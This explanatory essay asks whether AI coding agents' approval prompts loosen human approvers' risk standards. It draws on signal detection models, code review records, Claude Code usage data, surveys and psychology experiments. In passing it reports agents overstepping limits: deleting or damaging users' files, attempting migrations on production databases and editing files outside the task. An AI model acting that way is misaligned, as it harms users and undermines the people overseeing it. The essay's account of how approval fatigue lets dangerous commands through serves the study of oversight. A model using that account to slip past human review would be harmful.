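# Do AI agents' proposals change the risk standards of the people who approve them?

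## Approvals, risk standards and why approval rates rise

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and acts on other systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous input from their users. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, consider the ability to act the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An agent's mistaken command can delete files before anybody has read it, while a chatbot's mistaken advice does no damage until somebody follows it.

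Many agents therefore stop at certain points and ask a person for permission to act. The requested action is a proposal, and the person who accepts or rejects it is the approver. An approver who works with an agent every day may answer hundreds of these requests, and it is an open question whether that experience changes how much risk the approver accepts. The answer also matters because some systems now learn from past approvals when they can stop asking. If an agent's proposals had loosened the approver's standard, such a system would learn the looser standard.

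No known study tests this whole claim directly. The evidence comes from records of agent approvals, psychology experiments in other settings, and mathematical models. Much of it concerns approval rates, which can rise for several different reasons.

### What the approver sees

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a typical approval prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). The documentation's sample prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can reject the command, approve it, approve it and skip future prompts for commands of that form, or approve it and switch to automatic review. Read-only commands on a fixed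 list run without a prompt, so approvers don't review the simplest actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which the agent may read files, edit within a specified folder and run local commands there. Anything outside those limits needs the user's approval, and much of it is mundane. OpenAI and Anthropic now also let a second AI model review actions instead of the user, and recent versions of Claude Code start in that mode. People still answer prompts in Manual mode and wherever someone has written a rule that requires a prompt.

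An approval request usually interrupts other work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe a typical request as coming midway through a task, when the agent stops and the developer has to decide whether to approve a command or code change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving is also pursuing their own goal, checking the agent's accuracy and trying to foresee each step's possible consequences.

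Suppose a developer asks an agent to add loyalty points to an online shop. The agent first asks to edit one code file, then to run the tests, install a software package, and change a practice copy of the customer database. Late in the afternoon, it asks to run a migration, a script that alters a database's structure, on the live production database, which holds real customers' orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among the incidents in the company's internal log. If the developer approves the migration but would have refused it at nine that morning, something has changed, and we can't tell what from the approval alone.

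### Sensitivity and the cut-off

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to analyze the developer's answer. In its textbook case, a listener must say whether a faint tone is present in noise. An approver must similarly judge whether a proposal is harmful. Each proposal gives the approver an impression of risk, somewhere on a line from plainly safe to plainly dangerous. Harmful proposals tend to look riskier than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because a harmless script can look alarming and a destructive command can look routine. The approver picks a point on the line, called the cut-off, then rejects whatever looks riskier than that and accepts the rest.

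The theory separates the cut-off from sensitivity, which is how well the approver tells harmful proposals from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, note that sensitivity depends on factors such as the quality of the evidence and the attention available, while people can largely choose where to put the cut-off. As long as the groups overlap, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error. With a higher cut-off, the approver refuses fewer harmless proposals but approves more harmful ones.

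Researchers on human attention have long had to separate how well people detect signals from how much evidence they require before reporting one. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, applies signal detection theory because the share of signals caught doesn't distinguish between the two. The same distinction applies to the oversight of AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers how reviewers respond when a recommendation includes a long display of working. A convincing display might make errors harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity, or it might raise more doubts and make the reviewer readier to reject both sound and flawed work. The reviewers were language models, so the results can't be generalized to people, but people could be affected in either way.

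### Three routes from 81% to 90%

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose perceived risk has a mean of 0 for harmless proposals and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so sensitivity is 2. Suppose also that 5% of proposals are harmful and that the developer accepts proposals whose perceived risk is below a cut-off of 1. The developer then accepts a harmless proposal with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a harmful one with probability Φ(1 − 2) = 0.16. The overall approval rate is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16, or about 81%.

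A month later the approval rate is 90%. Perhaps the agent now writes tidier commands with clearer descriptions, so that harmless proposals look less risky by about 0.55 and fewer of them cause false alarms. Perhaps the proposals look just as they did and the developer's cut-off has moved from 1 to 1.5. Or perhaps the developer approves about half of the prompts unread and judges the others exactly as before. Per 1,000 proposals, 950 of them harmless and 50 harmful, the outcomes are these:

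| What changed | Approved in all | Harmless but rejected | Harmful but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 807 | 151 | 8 (16%) |
| Harmless proposals look plainer by 0.55 | 900 | 58 | 8 (16%) |
| Cut-off moves from 1 to 1.5 | 902 | 63 | 15 (31%) |
| About half of prompts approved unread | 902 | 77 | 29 (57%) |

The approval rate is nearly the same in the last three rows, while the number of harmful actions that get through ranges from 8 to 29. Real rates are similar (Anthropic puts acceptance of Claude Code's manual prompts at 93%), so the example is not extreme. Even if the agent in the example stopped making harmful proposals altogether, the approval rate would rise only from 81% to 84%, because most of the refused proposals are harmless ones that look risky.

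Knowing afterwards which proposals were harmful would help, but it would not show which prompts the developer had read. Suppose an analyst has that knowledge but does not suspect that half the prompts in the last row went unread. From that row's figures, the standard formulas would give a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a cut-off of about 1.4. The analyst would conclude that the developer had become less discerning and more lenient, even though the developer's sensitivity and cut-off had not changed on the prompts they read. Attention researchers face the same problem with long, monotonous watch-keeping tasks. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, treats moved cut-offs and lapses as separate general causes of the decline in performance over time.

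### The risk standard behind the cut-off

A person's cut-off can move without their attitude to risk changing. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) lists three things that determine where the cut-off should lie: how similar the harmful and harmless groups look, how common the harmful group is, and what is gained or lost with each kind of right and wrong answer. Only the last concerns how much harm a person will accept.

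The risk standard is how much expected harm an approver accepts for a given benefit. In the example one number can express it, the cost ratio K: how many times worse it is to approve a harmful proposal than to reject a harmless one. An approver who weighs the two errors this way should accept a proposal as long as its chance of being harmful is below 1/(1 + K). That chance depends on how risky the proposal looks and on the share p of proposals that the approver believes to be harmful. Combining the two by Bayes' rule, and writing s for sensitivity, gives

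best cut-off = s/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln K] / s

Maniscalco and colleagues derive this rule for maximising expected reward. The version here sets the zero point at the average harmless proposal and inverts their cost ratio, so that a larger K means a stricter approver. The rule holds when both groups have the same spread. "Best" means best for someone with that K, so the answer depends on the approver.

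With s = 2 and p = 0.05, a cut-off of 1 is right for an approver with K = 19, who accepts a chance of harm of up to 5%. The cut-off of 1.5 could result from a fall in K from 19 to 7, which is a changed risk standard because the approver now accepts a chance of harm of up to 12.5%. It could also result from a fall in the believed share of harmful proposals from 5% to 1.9%, with the risk standard unchanged at K = 19. The approver's answers would be identical in the two cases.

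A better agent can justify a larger move than that. If harmful proposals fall from 5% to 1%, the best cut-off rises by ln(99/19)/2, or about 0.83, to 1.83. The developer then approves about 96% of all proposals and 43% of the harmful ones. Only 10 proposals in 1,000 are now harmful, so about 4 harmful actions get through, down from 8. With the same risk standard, the developer is more lenient towards each proposal, and less harm results. If the developer wrongly believes that the agent has improved, and 5% of proposals are still harmful, the same cut-off lets through about 22 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals. This misplaced trust is a mistake about the agent that accurate figures could correct, whereas a developer whose K had fallen would go on approving after seeing them.

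People adjust their cut-offs to what they believe about frequency, at least in the laboratory. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, participants in two experiments (43 and 39 people) were asked to report touches they could barely feel. When the experimenters said a touch was likely, participants needed less evidence to report one, and the cut-off moved by 0.21 on average in both experiments. Detecting faint touches is very different from approving shell commands, and the experimenters told participants the probabilities, whereas an approver has to work them out from experience.

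It takes many uneventful approvals to show that an agent's rate of harmful proposals has fallen from 5% to 1%. A run of 73 harmless proposals is about 20 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 5% rate, but a run of a few dozen is only weak evidence of the improvement. The past proposals must also resemble the one under review. Seventy good file edits are some evidence about the next file edit, but rather little about a migration on the production database.

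K also depends on what is at stake. Most bad file edits are easy to undo, but customer orders lost in a bad database migration may be hard to recover. If a bad migration does ten times as much harm as a bad edit and the benefit is the same, an approver who accepts a constant amount of expected harm should use a K of 190 for migrations, which lowers the best cut-off from 1 to about −0.15. At that level the developer would refuse more than half of even the harmless migrations or, more sensibly, would stop and investigate until the harmful ones were easier to recognise. So an approval rate that stays level while the proposals grow more serious may be a sign that the risk standard has loosened.

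Users with low sensitivity have trouble telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, so they gain little from refusing and may approve almost everything, even if they care as much about harm as any expert. Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise, along with fatigue, as a reason why users approve commands they do not fully understand. Suppose such a user has a sensitivity of 1, correctly believes that 1% of proposals are harmful, and keeps K at 19. The best cut-off is then about 2.15, which lets through 98% of harmless proposals and 87% of harmful ones.

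All of this describes what a consistent approver would do. But Lynn and colleagues report that people in experiments do not easily adapt their cut-offs to the actual payoffs, and bring their own expectations to the task. A K inferred from an approver's answers is therefore an estimate, and it can be wrong even when the counts behind it are right.

### Four explanations for a rising approval rate

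When approvals rise, the agent may simply be making proposals that are safer or easier to recognize as harmless. The developer in the online shop would still refuse the version of the migration that they would have refused at nine in the morning.

Justified trust is a change in the developer's beliefs. The developer approves a request they would once have rejected, because a relevant record shows that such requests from the agent are seldom harmful. If an untested agent replaced this one, the developer's earlier caution should return.

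If the developer's risk standard has changed, the developer knows how likely the migration is to go wrong and wants the loyalty points no more than before, but now finds that chance acceptable. The claim that agents change their approvers' risk standards depends on this explanation, which is the hardest to establish because beliefs about the agent can produce the same answers.

When attention lapses, the developer approves the migration without judging it and may be unable to say afterwards what the request was. This can happen even to developers who are careful elsewhere. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Justified trust can also lead to lapsed attention, because a developer with good reason to expect harmless requests has less reason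 to read each one, and then cannot notice when the requests change.

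## What records of real approvals show

Code review records come closest to tracking the same approvers over time. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, a set of edits for someone else to check. On GitHub, which hosts most such projects, the reviewer can approve the pull request, request changes or only comment. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so their reviewers decide whether to approve agents' proposals, although they judge finished work rather than a single command in the middle of a task.

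### The same reviewers, early and late

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Their data cover about seven months of 2025 and come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests to GitHub projects. The 400 reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that approvals made up 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. They also cut each person's sequence of reviews into tenths, which shows a larger change from one end to the other:

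| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | about 61% | about 52% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

An inline comment is a remark attached to a particular line of code. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. The rise was clearest for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For the agent Devin it was 3.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

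Most of these reviews were neither approvals nor refusals, and one person can review the same pull request several times. A reviewer who comments twice before approving each pull request approves in a third of their reviews. If the agent's code improves and the reviewer needs to comment only once, that share rises to half, even though they approve no more pull requests than before.

The share of agents' code that projects accept may have changed very little. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In popular Python projects, it estimated the chance that an agent's pull request would be merged, or accepted into the project, at 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no significant differences. The study tracked projects rather than individual reviewers, and its data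 run until November 2025, so the two studies can both be right. Both results would fit reviewers who reach much the same verdicts with less argument. In one project the paper describes, a reviewer put an early pull request from the agent Devin through several rounds of revision, partly because Devin had edited a file it should have left alone. Much later, the same reviewer approved another of Devin's pull requests with minimal discussion, after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks.

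Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. The median number of changed lines stayed flat, so smaller changes don't explain it. Size is a poor guide to risk, though, since one altered line in a payment routine can do more damage than a rewritten manual. They also ran a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, using experience and calendar date to predict approval. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of the reviewers, while the date had little effect on average. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and a regression on ten or twenty reviews can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of the date.

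The comparison with human-written code is more informative. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and people's code in 37.8%. By July, approval of agents' code had risen to 41.7%, while approval of people's code had fallen to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, when there were only 207 reviews. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, more cautiously reports no clear trend in approval of human code. The comparison uses monthly totals because too few reviewers had enough data for a person-by-person test.

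On either description, reviewers did not become more lenient toward all proposals. That counts against a general loosening of the risk standard, because reviewers willing to accept more expected harm should accept it from human colleagues too. The data could still be explained by reviewers loosening their standard only for agents, by their forming a better opinion of agents, or by the agents being better.

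Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because of reviewers' inline comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose rate held steady wrote about as many. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would have approved more but inspected just as deeply. However, inline comments are often objections, so a reviewer who finds less to object to will write fewer of them, even if they read just as closely. A reviewer with good grounds for trust may also reasonably inspect less.

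Yu, Liu and Zhang also found that comments stayed about as specific over time, though they had expected them to become vaguer. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, and they stayed about as likely to point to particular code or ask for a particular change. Also unexpectedly, approval rates tended to change before the comments became more or less technical, so the wording gave no early warning. The data show fewer comments of the same quality, which is what a reviewer would leave after reading half the pull requests carefully and approving the rest with little scrutiny. If reviewers had been skimming everything, their comments should have become shorter or vaguer.

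The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of agents' code over time, and that the rise in approval would be rational if the agents improved. The main agents in the data all received updates during 2025.

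### The case for justified trust

Reviewers had some reason to approve more of agents' code. They began the year more sceptical of it than of people's code, but later evidence does not support that scepticism. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and identified those that had introduced bugs. The agents' contributions were about as prone to defects as the human ones or less so, and most of the differences were not significant. A reviewer who learned this from experience and stopped treating agents' code with special suspicion would approve more of it without changing their risk standard.

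Developers also learn what to delegate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merge rates for agents' changes to build settings and software dependencies were usually above 80%, while rates for changes that involved evaluating AI models fell to 60% or lower in at least part of the period. A team that gives its agent more of the routine work will therefore approve a larger share of the agent's changes even if nobody has become more lenient, and counting changed lines would not reveal this shift. If the harder work then goes to people, that could also help explain why approvals of human code did not rise.

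Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task but still do damage along the way. Even so, the higher success rate gave staff good reason to intervene less.

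Most of what agents do also seems to carry little risk. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When serious harm is that rare, even a strict approver may be right to accept nearly everything.

Trust in an agent is justified only if it follows that agent's own record. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and finds that, on several measures, code quality and later maintenance differ more among agents than between agents and people. Yet among the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data who worked with more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. If these reviewers had judged each agent on its own record, the increases would probably have differed more, so they may have formed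 an opinion of agents in general. However, the groups are small, and all three agents may have improved.

Defect counts for merged code are also limited as evidence for trusting agents, because they cover only code that reviewers approved. They therefore reflect the reviewers' care as well as the agents' skill. If reviewers became less careful because earlier merged code had few defects, the next batch might have more.

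### Approvals in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code can turn off approval prompts for a whole session, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic also notes that the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may be people changing a setting that never suited them.

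Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The higher rate at least makes it unlikely that experienced users had all stopped paying attention.

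But most of the interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each action can correct the agent at every prompt, but without prompts, they mainly have to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. A user might therefore interrupt more often and still let more harmful actions through.

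Turning off the prompts is a single decision about everything the agent will do in a session. Users may do it because the agent has a good record, because they are tired of prompts or because they tolerate more damage, and the share of sessions run without prompts looks the same in each case. Anthropic also measured how long the agent works without stopping, and found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause. It names growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as likely contributors.

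Users who keep permission prompts on accept nearly all of them. Alongside the 93% acceptance rate mentioned earlier, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. By then, 62% of users had at some time skipped permission checks altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the mix of people and commands behind the average had been changing. The four-point difference therefore doesn't show that users became more lenient.

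An approval rate of 97% does not show inattention either. The careful approver in the earlier example accepted about 96% of proposals from an agent whose proposals were harmful 1% of the time, while demanding the same protection as before. Anthropic's better argument is that users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, so the same people are evidently able to say no. But users may also reject a plan because it has harmless flaws or because they prefer another approach, so we should expect even someone who reads every prompt to reject plans more often than prompts.

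### What developers report about themselves

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 developers who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about how they handle permission requests. About a third (33.6%) of those 107 said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

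One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another almost gave up reviewing when a deadline was three hours away. Both accounts describe lapsed attention, and asking people how careful they are cannot show whether their risk standards changed.

Among respondents, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool they trusted from experience or reputation. One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

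In the survey, 56.1% of developers also said they would never give an agent root access, which means full control of the computer, and 61.7% said they would never let it see sensitive data. Such refusals should be rarer if long use of agents weakened every standard. But Salerno and colleagues surveyed people only once, and what people say they would refuse can differ from what they accept when asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the assistant should have done.

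Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and the clicks alone do not show that they want a system to make the same choice in future. A small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports this warning. Of its 16 participants, 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. A system that learned from those 13 people would treat a wish for fewer interruptions as consent to the actions.

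Reading carefully does not always help, because some prompts do not show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A developer could read that prompt in full, apply their usual risk standard and still approve something disastrous, which would be a failure of sensitivity.

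### Approvals of commands known to be dangerous

None of these records of everyday work measures the risk of the proposals each approver saw. The GitHub data contain verdicts and line counts, the usage figures cover sessions and prompts, and the survey relies on respondents' memories.

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

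The agent's improvement cannot explain that fall, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, but other factors might. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing manual prompts with its own automatic reviewer.

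About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before repetition could have had much effect, and 95% approved it later. Even at face value, exposure to the agent's earlier prompts can therefore account for at most 12 of those 95 percentage points. The testers probably did not read the command, did not understand it or did not think it could do any harm in a test. It is hard to believe that so many professionals judged a clearly dangerous command acceptable.

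The decline from 17% to 5% has at least three possible causes. First, testers may have relaxed their risk standard, which is expressed by the cost ratio K. In the signal detection model of the previous section, with a sensitivity of 2, the decline requires the cut-off to rise by about 0.7, and a fourfold fall in K would produce that rise. Second, testers may have come to think harmful prompts were less likely, which would be reasonable after 50 harmless prompts in a row. A fourfold fall in the odds they gave to a prompt being harmful would raise the cut-off by the same amount. Third, they may have judged the prompts they read exactly as before but read about 70% fewer of them. Distinguishing these causes would require further measurements, such as how long each tester looked at the prompt and how dangerous they thought it was.

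scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers had missed 86%. The comparison is rough because the commands and the people were different, and the game told its players to look for threats. Still, the high share of threats should have lowered the players' cut-offs. Within a run, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more towards the end, although the game's author suspects that some were rushing to beat the clock.

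## Are risk standards fixed or formed while deciding?

In the signal detection model, each approver has a fixed cost ratio K and applies it at every prompt. Many psychologists doubt that people have such numbers. In his 1995 article "The Construction of Preference", the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. If approvals work this way, the developer who is asked to approve the production migration late in the afternoon has no existing standard to apply, and the circumstances of the request can help form one.

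### The same options, different answers

The classic evidence comes from bets. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

When people had to choose one of two bets to play, they often took the safer one. When the same people had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they usually asked more for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Someone with a fixed ranking of the two bets would not choose one and then put a higher price on the other. A likely explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus more on how much money the bet could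 win.

Ethical judgements can also reverse depending on how the question is asked. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) described pairs of programmes for treating an invented cancer, where one programme saved more patients and the other spared them a painful symptom. Participants who chose the more ethical programme or rated both favoured the one that saved more lives in 60% of cases. Others were given a pair with one survival rate missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally ethical. Their figures implied a preference for saving more lives in 85% of cases. Lemli and Landy found the same kind of reversal when 138 students answered in two formats at least 13 days apart.

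This matters when comparing an approver's rules with their decisions. An approver answers a permission prompt with a yes or no about one action, while a security policy may set the maximum acceptable chance of data loss. The two could imply different values of K even at the same time, so a team whose approvals are looser than its written policy has not necessarily become more lenient.

Preference reversals between question formats don't by themselves show that a risk standard will drift, because an approval prompt has the same format on the first day and the hundredth. Even if people form each answer afresh, their answers could vary around the same average for years. The standard drifts only if something pushes the answers in one direction and the effect lasts.

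Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, found one such push in an experiment where participants chose repeatedly between a safer payment and a riskier one, with the odds and amounts on the screen. People took more risks when they knew they would see the outcome of each choice, and they did so from the first choice, before they had seen any outcomes. Since the odds were displayed, a changed belief about the danger probably doesn't explain the effect. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute it partly to curiosity, because the safer option leaves less to find out. Curiosity about whether an agent's migration works might similarly lead a developer to approve it, although the participants risked only missing out on points. The effect also depended on whether people expected feedback in that round, so it doesn't show that a changed standard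 lasts.

### False feedback about one's own choices

In *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences* (2022), Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about their earlier choices can change their later choices. The 240 participants each made 63 choices between a gamble and a certain amount, for example a 1% chance of winning £400 or a sure £5.20. Half the participants faced possible gains and half faced possible losses. Everyone then saw the same choices again, with what were presented as their previous answers highlighted, and had to confirm those answers by choosing again. For a randomly selected half of the participants, the highlighted answer was the opposite of the one they had given. Finally, everyone made the choices a third time with nothing highlighted.

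The share of risk-averse preferences changed as follows:

| | Before false feedback | During false feedback | Afterwards | Afterwards, in the group with correct feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 85% | 68% | 73% | 87% |
| Losses | 24% | 51% | 40% | 24% |

People who saw false feedback moved towards the choices they had supposedly made, and part of the change remained after the highlighting was gone. But both changes were also towards 50%, the rate random answers would produce. Some participants may have been confused by the false feedback, or stopped taking the task seriously, without coming to like different gambles. The experiment took about 17 minutes and the gambles were hypothetical, so we can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day or hold with real money at stake.

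Coding agents do not normally misreport what their users approved. But a developer who approves half of all prompts without reading them builds up a history of approvals they never considered. If they later use that history to judge what risks they find acceptable, their inattention could loosen their risk standard. No known study has tested this.

The idea of misleading people about their own choices comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with moral statements, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements before participants read them aloud and explained their ratings. Participants accepted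 a little over half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. More than half of the participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the session, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's opinion changed permanently.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of answers from AI models. Companies use such comparisons to train those models. After 4 of the 20 comparisons, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for their reasons. Participants let 91% of these swaps pass without objection. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

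Wu's participants had little reason to care which answer won, and the page did not let them compare the two again. 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, so some had noticed more than they reported at the time. The experiment did not test whether a swap changed anyone's later judgements, but Wu cites earlier research in which people's later choices between faces followed the false feedback, and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions.

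### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their standards when no one is deceiving them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for grading a model's outputs. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them discover their criteria. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift.

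Some of the changes made the criteria stricter. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

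This is the closest anyone has come to observing the process at issue, because people lowered a requirement after seeing an AI system's output. But a stray common noun does no harm, and the participants may have realised that their first rule was stricter than they needed. Whether the earlier or the later criterion should count is a separate question. One participant also resisted changing standards, twice failing an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Approvers may feel the same pressure for consistency, which would preserve strict standards as well as loose ones.

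Later research has partly confirmed the finding. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people added criteria after seeing outputs, often about formatting and readability, and raises the question of how much of this was real drift and how much was a response to those particular outputs. Tool designers have largely accepted the idea. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that builds its criteria from examples because users can't state them all in advance.

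Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) ran a stricter test in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, along with AI-generated ideas. The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's score could be measurement error. The weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. Despite the paper's title, its results are better evidence of noisy judgements than of drift in one direction.

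### Stable people, unstable choices

Other research suggests that people do have a lasting attitude to risk. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included self-descriptions, questions about real habits such as smoking and gambling, and games or lotteries, most of them played for money. They found a general factor, a single score that captures what many of the measures have in common, which came mainly from the self-descriptions. In the 109 people who took the tests again after six months, the factor's reliability was 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*.

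By contrast, the games and lotteries barely correlated with people's self-descriptions (0.06 on average) or with one another (0.08). Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on risk-taking from 579,114 people and estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported habits and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

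An approval resembles a behavioural task in that the approver chooses between concrete options. Someone who sincerely describes themselves as cautious may therefore approve more risky commands than a colleague who claims to enjoy risk. But approving prompts is also a daily habit, and habits can be very stable, with an estimated reliability of 0.91 for smoking. We don't know whether approvals are more like behavioural tasks or measures of habits.

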